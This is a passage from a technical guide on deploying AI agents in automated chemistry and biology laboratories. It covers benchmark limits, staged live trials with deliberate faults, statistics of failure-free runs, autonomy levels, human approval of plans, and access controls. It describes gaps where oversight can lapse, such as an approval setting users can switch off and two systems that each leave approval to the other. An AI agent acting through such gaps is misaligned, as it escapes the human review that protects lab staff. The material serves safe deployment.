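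An operator has to supply an estimate of how often dangerous tasks come up. As an illustration, if one task in 200 is dangerous and the agent underestimates the risk in a third of those, it will underestimate a serious risk about once every 600 tasks, or once a month at 20 tasks a day. The agent's error rate in a real laboratory could differ widely from its benchmark result.

A model that answered all 21 of *LabOPBench*'s safety questions correctly could still have a true error rate as high as 13%, at 95% confidence. With 164 tasks and no errors, that upper limit falls to about 2%. A laboratory can use the same calculation to work out how many live runs it needs to establish that an agent's error rate is acceptably low.

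Even a large set of test questions may omit the most important hazard on a particular bench. For example, two drains might empty into one waste bottle, where the mixed waste would release chlorine. An agent could score well on general chemistry questions and still miss this, so the operator has to add that case to the test to find out whether the agent would notice it.

### Using a benchmark score

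A low score is often more useful to an operator than a high one. A model that fails to recognise hazards in written descriptions should not plan experiments unsupervised, and the operator can learn this without testing it with real solvent. A high score only qualifies the model for the next test. *BEAKER* likewise warns against reading its results as proof that a model is ready for autonomous work.

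A benchmark score applies to the model version and software that the researchers tested. In *EmbodiedLab*, giving four of the weaker agents a set of ready-made movement skills raised their success rates by 10 to 27 points. The same model's success rate could drop by a similar amount in a laboratory whose software offers fewer functions than the benchmark's.

Li and colleagues list five things that reports on physical agents rarely state: the cost of the tests, how much the results vary, whether the agent could see or query the judge, how often the judge is wrong, and how the simulation relates to reality. The judge's error rate is especially important when the judge is a model, since the best visual detector in FailBench reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.77. A supplier's claim of 90% success is hard to interpret without these details.

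Published results soon go out of date as new models are released, and a newer version may not be safer. In *LabSafety Bench*, Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse than the older Gemini 1.5 Flash at predicting consequences. Operators should therefore test again whenever they change models.

For the illustrative bench, the operator could write 30 cases based on its own hazards and near misses, such as the shared waste bottle, a reactor vessel smaller than the record says, and a vial without a cap. It should keep the cases private and make ten of them ordinary, safe requests that the agent should carry out. If a new model scores higher on public benchmarks but misses the waste bottle hazard that its predecessor caught, the operator should keep the old model until someone has found out why.

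## Live trials, human approval and wider independence

An agent that passes all 30 of a laboratory's private test cases has still never moved anything on that laboratory's bench. Live trials add the dangers one at a time, so that an early mistake does little harm and its cause is easier to find. The order below suits the illustrative bench, and the run counts are also illustrative.

| Stage | What the trial must show | Who signs | What sends the agent back |
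|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnected run | 50 plans with every command within the limits, and correct answers to forbidden requests | The engineer who maintains the software | A command outside the limits, or a refusal of safe work |
| Motion without materials | The arm keeps its clearance, and the door switch and emergency stop work from every position | The safety officer | Any contact, or a stop that takes longer than the hazard assessment assumed |
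| Water or dye | The right volumes by weight, and a correct count of tips and liquid after a fault | The technician who runs the bench | An unexplained gap between the record and the balance |
| Cheap reagents at reduced speed | A familiar reaction gives its usual yield and heats up as predicted | The chemist and the safety officer | A safeguard trips, or the yield is unusual |
| Supervised real work | 300 runs at full speed without a safety violation | The chemist and the safety officer | A violation, or a rescue by the supervisor |
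| Unattended work | Alerts reach someone in time, and the safe state lasts until that person arrives | The head of the laboratory | A missed alert, a violation or a change to the system |

In the disconnected run, a stand-in program receives the agent's commands and returns plausible readings. The run shows which commands the agent would have sent to the equipment, but the readings are only as realistic as the stand-in program.

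Reduced speed makes collisions gentler, since an arm at half speed carries a quarter of the kinetic energy, but it also changes the chemistry. If a plate takes twice as long to fill, the first wells react for longer before the last are ready, so a procedure that works at reduced speed may give different results at full speed. The supervised stage therefore has to run at the speed the laboratory will use later.

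If a supervisor straightens a crooked plate just before the gripper reaches it, the log should count that run as a failure. Nobody would be there to straighten the plate at night, so counting the run as a success would make the supervised success rate overstate how well the system works unattended.

*Safe-SDL* offers a reasonable basis for deciding who signs. It makes scientists responsible for the purpose of the research, safety engineers and compliance officers for the limits, and integrators and vendors for the hardware. One person may hold several of these roles on a small bench, but the chemist waiting for the results should not be the only one to sign.

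### Deliberate faults and repeat tests

A trial in which nothing goes wrong doesn't test the safeguards, so the operator should cause faults at every stage. In the disconnected run, the stand-in can report a temperature that stays at 40 °C however long the heater runs. Someone can open the guard door while the empty arm is moving. With water in the reactor, the operator can freeze the control software during heating to see whether the watchdog acts. During unattended work, the operator can send an unannounced alert at three in the morning to test whether the person on call responds.

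The operator should write down the correct response before causing the fault, because almost any response can look reasonable afterwards. If a safeguard passes all ten of its tests, its failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Such tests are good at finding errors such as a wire in the wrong socket, but the safeguard's reliability figure has to be based on the functional safety of its parts.

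Any change to the system puts some of the earlier evidence in doubt. How far back to go depends on what changed.

| Change | Restart from | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model, prompt or harness | Disconnected run | Old requests may now produce new plans |
| Driver or device description | Motion without materials | A unit, sign or limit may be wrong |
| Arm, gripper, vessel or layout | Motion without materials, after a new hazard assessment | Distances and volumes have changed |
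| Reagent or procedure | Cheap reagents or a very small volume | Heat and timing may differ |

A model can also change without anyone planning it. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) draws on agents in use at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility in Illinois. It describes software that switches to a local model when the preferred one is unreachable, and recommends that the switch be visible to the user or need a person's approval. The substitute also needs its own trials, since it will take over in the middle of a run that a different model planned. An operator who cannot run two sets of trials can have the equipment finish the current step and stop.

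Du and colleagues also recommend that laboratories review and number each release of their tools and written procedures, and keep a way to return to the previous one. If a new driver fails its trial, the laboratory can go back to a version that passed.

### What 300 clean runs can show

Suppose each run fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean series, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce such a series only 5% of the time:

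(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

For 300 runs, *p* is about 1%. An agent with that failure rate would still complete 300 runs without a failure about one time in 20.

| Clean runs | Highest compatible failure rate | Failures per 1,000 runs | Time needed at 20 runs a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95 | 1.5 days |
| 100 | 3.0% | 30 | 5 days |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10 | 15 days |
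| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 | 50 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 150 days |

A 1% failure rate, or one failure every five days at 20 runs a day, may be tolerable if each failure ruins a plate, but not if it burns a technician. Suppose 1% of runs include a command that would overheat the reactor, and the thermal cut-out fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. The reactor then overheats once in 100,000 runs, or about once in 14 years. Demonstrating that rate by running the whole bench would take about 300,000 runs without overheating, or 41 years. Live trials can measure how often the agent makes mistakes, but protection from rare accidents has to come from separate safeguards, each with its own evidence of reliability.

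The calculation also fails if the runs are not independent. Suppose the 300 runs took place on ten days, with 30 runs a day, and everyone used the same morning calibration. A bad calibration would affect all 30 runs together. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective number of runs,

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where *m* is the number of runs in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between the outcomes within a group. With *ρ* = 0.1, the 300 runs are worth only 77, and the highest compatible failure rate rises to nearly 4%. If every run on a given day must succeed or fail together, *ρ* = 1, the series is worth 10 runs and the limit is 26%. A series without failures gives no way to estimate *ρ*, so the operator should spread the trials over different days, reagent lots, staff and wordings of the request.

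Restarting the count after each failure is a subtler mistake. An agent with a 1% failure rate will eventually produce 300 clean runs in a row, after about 1,900 runs on average, so a laboratory that reports only its last 300 runs hasn't shown that the rate is below 1%. The count should restart from zero only when someone has found and fixed the cause, because the fixed agent is a different system. Otherwise every run should count, and with one failure it takes about 470 runs in total to support the same 1% limit.

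Some failed runs also look successful. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026), which has not been peer reviewed, lists silent failures, drift, contamination and sample mix-ups among the persistent problems of biological experiments. If the checks miss 30% of failures, 300 apparently clean runs support a failure-rate limit no lower than 1.4%.

### Safe-SDL's levels of autonomy

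*Safe-SDL* divides independence into six levels.

| Level | What the agent does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | Gives advice | Control everything |
| 1, assisted | Carries out steps | Approve each step |
| 2, human on the loop | Runs the work | Watch continuously |
| 3, bounded autonomy | Works alone within a strict operational design domain | Stand by |
| 4, supervised autonomy | Works alone for long periods | Check periodically |
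| 5, full autonomy | Works without people | Nothing, which the framework regards as out of reach at present |

*Safe-SDL* recommends moving an agent from level 2 to level 3 only after enough work without incident to support the safety claim statistically, "typically hundreds of successful operations". By the formula above, 200 clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of 1.5%, and 900 with 0.3%. The meaning of "operation" matters even more than the number. If an operation is a single step and a run has 20 steps, 300 operations amount to only 15 runs, which are compatible with a failure rate of 18%. *Safe-SDL* has no trial data of its own to support its figure, so an operator should first choose an acceptable failure rate and then calculate the number of runs needed.

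After a safety incident or a broken limit, the agent automatically drops one level of independence. It can rise again only after someone has found the root cause and verified the correction. Because the demotion is automatic, nobody has to argue for it as a deadline approaches, but it gives staff a reason to keep quiet about near misses. Software should therefore record blocked commands and tripped safeguards automatically.

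It makes more sense to assign levels to individual tasks than to a whole bench. The same agent might work at level 3 when diluting dye and at level 1 when heating a flammable solvent. A supplier's level number also needs to be given with its scale, since Ginkgo Bioworks' *What is an autonomous lab?* uses a different set of six levels.

### Why constant requests lead to careless approval

At level 1, a person approves every step. The illustrative agent sends 200 commands a day, of which one in 10,000 is dangerous. Reviewing them at 30 seconds each takes 100 minutes a day, and the reviewer sees a dangerous command about once every 50 days, after weeks in which every command was safe to approve.

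*Safe-SDL* warns that too much information makes operators less attentive, and that they may approve plans without properly checking them as agents get faster and more complex. This is plausible, but the paper does not measure it. A laboratory can test reviewers' attention by adding some dangerous plans to the approval queue and having the software block them whatever the reviewer decides. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 such plans, the estimated detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 46% to 88%.

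When an agent sends fewer approval requests, the person reviewing them has time to read each one. Du and colleagues recommend human confirmation for instrument actions that are consequential or irreversible, and for operations that alter data on the host computer. On the illustrative bench, that would cover adding reagent, heating anything flammable and using an irreplaceable sample. A first attempt at a new procedure should also require approval. Once the motion trials are complete, the agent can move an empty plate without approval.

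The request itself should let the reviewer find a mistake without opening five other windows. For example:

> The plan is to add 5 ml of reagent B to the reactor over 30 minutes, then hold the reactor at 75 °C for one hour. Nobody can remove the reagent once the pump starts. This uses 5 of the 25 ml available. The highest predicted temperature is 77 °C, and the limit is 80 °C. The change since the last approved plan is that reagent B replaces reagent A. The plan assumes the default stirring speed. Approval lapses at 15:00 or if anyone changes the vessel.

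The line about what has changed is probably the most valuable, because most plans resemble the previous one and reviewers skim the familiar parts.

### Osprey's approval of whole plans

Osprey, a software framework from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, lets a person approve an agent's complete plan. In *Osprey*, Hellert, Montenegro and Sulcal (2025) contrast this with agents that choose one tool at a time, which leave few natural points for a person to intervene before a costly or irreversible action. The framework operates in the control room of the Advanced Light Source, a particle accelerator that supplies X-rays and ultraviolet light to more than 40 experimental stations.

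Osprey first turns the conversation into a defined task and selects the relevant tools. It then writes a plan listing every step and the inputs each one needs from earlier steps. A person can approve, edit or reject the plan before any tool runs. The software saves its state while it waits, so the work can resume from the same point.

In one demonstration, an operator asked Osprey to vary the gap of the insertion devices (rows of magnets that make the electron beam emit X-rays) and measure the beam's size. Each device had to go from its widest gap to its narrowest and back, stopping at 30 points in each direction. At each point, the system waited five seconds and then took five readings in about one second. Approving each of the roughly 60 settings separately would have meant a request every six seconds for six minutes. An operator can judge the plan as a whole, including whether the range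 of gaps is sensible. Hellert and colleagues say that an expert would normally need several hours to prepare and carry out the measurement by hand.

The operator also needs to check the measurement script, which doesn't exist yet when they approve the plan because writing it is one of the plan's steps. Osprey can therefore pause again and show the generated code before running it. The operator then does two careful reviews instead of rushing through 60.

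*Safe-SDL* describes Osprey as requiring human approval before it interacts with hardware. Hellert and colleagues, however, describe approval as a setting that users can turn on or off with a typed command while the system is running, though at the Advanced Light Source every machine-control step requires it. Anyone who installs Osprey should check the setting and restrict who can change it. On the illustrative bench, neither the agent nor the chemist who made the request should be able to turn approval off.

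An approved plan, like an approved script, can go out of date when the bench changes. Du and colleagues recommend tying each approval to a specific target, change and set of conditions, and rechecking those conditions just before execution. An agent should never treat its memory of an earlier approval for a similar plan as permission.

An agent's commands can go unreviewed when two pieces of software each leave approval to the other. Du and colleagues describe BAIT MCP, a server that lets agents operate many of the Advanced Photon Source's instruments. Its developers deliberately left out an approval step because they want the harness to handle approval in one place. If the harness has no approval step either, the agent's commands move the hardware without review. Operators can test whether a person is asked for approval by having the agent send a harmless command, such as moving an empty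 stage by a millimetre.

### AutoDNA and the dispute over oversight

At AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, AI agents run experiments with little step-by-step human approval. A Japanese news article, *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか* (中村, 2026), reports that the research appeared in *Nature* on 4 November 2026. Several agents divide the work of reading the literature, choosing reagents, writing procedures and instrument code, and analysing results. They coordinate more than 20 kinds of equipment. In one demonstration, the laboratory encoded data, synthesised DNA to hold it, stored and sequenced the DNA, and recovered the data without error after 11,382 equipment operations.

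The 11,382 operations belong to one connected process, so they amount to far fewer independent trials. DNA storage schemes also usually include redundant data, which lets a message survive some faulty operations.

Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, notes that people still built and configured the laboratory, prepared reagents, refilled supplies, dealt with a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The experiments involved only nucleic acids, not cells or animals. On *Safe-SDL*'s scale, this setup looks closest to level 3.

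Turner quotes the synthetic biologist Julius Lucks, who told *Nature*'s news reporter that once the operation is set up, "you're not in the loop" and can't keep track of it. Haibo Chen, a co-author of the research, replied that the laboratory would need a dedicated biosafety and biosecurity plan, with explicit human authorisation and the ability to monitor and pause experiments in progress. Chen thereby concedes much of Lucks's point, since a person needs to be able to monitor and pause experiments to stay in the loop.

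The two may still want different amounts of oversight. A person could approve each experiment and be able to pause it without watching 11,382 operations. That seems a sensible division of work for synthesising harmless DNA sequences. Lucks's objection is stronger where a mistake could injure someone before the next scheduled check.

In a commentary in *Nature*, James Zou treats biosecurity as a separate problem and calls for screening proposed experiments before they run. AutoDNA already simulates its instrument code. The simulation can catch errors such as measuring a sample before loading it, but it cannot catch a correctly written procedure for making something dangerous. Turner adds that laboratories need access controls and records of who authorised the work, and that tests of the screening should let agents take actions instead of only producing text.

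### Who may send commands

*Automated Laboratory Security Tiers*, a framework for automated biology laboratories, gives three reasons why access matters more once software runs the equipment. Computer control exposes the equipment to cyberattacks. Remote operation lets people use the instruments without entering the building. Linking several instruments may allow work, such as pathogen synthesis, that no single instrument could do.

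Du and colleagues recommend putting a gateway between the agent's computer and the control system. The gateway exposes a chosen list of values, each read-only unless the task requires changing it. It can also log the agent's traffic and limit the rate of commands. For the illustrative bench, the permissions might be as follows.

| Who or what | Permission |
|---|---|
| Planning agent | Reads permitted values and submits plans, but sends no commands |
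| Execution software | Sends only the commands in an approved plan, within the permitted values |
| Chemist | Approves plans and pauses runs |
| Technician | Pauses runs, moves equipment by hand and resets it after a stop |
| Safety officer | Changes limits and permissions while the bench is stopped |

The Advanced Photon Source applies this approach to its accelerator, where one control system has a few million channels and every experiment depends on the same machine. Most of Osprey's work there is read-only, such as searching two years of records for beam monitors that keep failing. Software checks each permitted change against a list of allowed channels and a limit for each. When the agent measures the quality of the beam, it runs an existing routine instead of writing the control logic.

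Each agent should have its own account, so that the equipment can confirm which agent is sending a command and an operator can revoke that agent's access without locking out staff. Du and colleagues advise keeping passwords and keys inside the services that need them. An agent that never holds the reactor's key cannot leak it or paste it into a script. If one agent delegates work to another, the second should get only the authority its task needs.

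Two legitimate users can still send conflicting commands, so Du and colleagues want every route to an instrument to share one lock. The queue behind BAIT MCP rejects an agent's command while an experiment is running, but it can't detect a command from a separate program or a person moving a motor by hand. The lock should therefore be as close to the hardware as possible.

A standard for connecting devices does not automatically include these controls. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic MHS Lets AI Agents Control Machines, Raising Security Questions* (2026) notes that Anthropic's announcement of its hardware standard gives no details of authentication, role-based permissions, network isolation or audit logs. The standard may already have these controls or gain them later, but a laboratory in the preview should supply its own until it can test them.

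The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology gives these decisions some structure through four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. *Safe-SDL* matches them to human oversight, the operational design domain, the digital twin's predictions and the software that blocks unsafe commands. The framework is high-level guidance for AI in general, so it doesn't specify details such as which pump an agent may start. *Automated Laboratory Security Tiers* holds the people and organisations that run an automated laboratory accountable for its safety and security, whoever or whatever designed the experiment. Each agent's account should therefore have a named person responsible for it, and the log should record that name beside every command.
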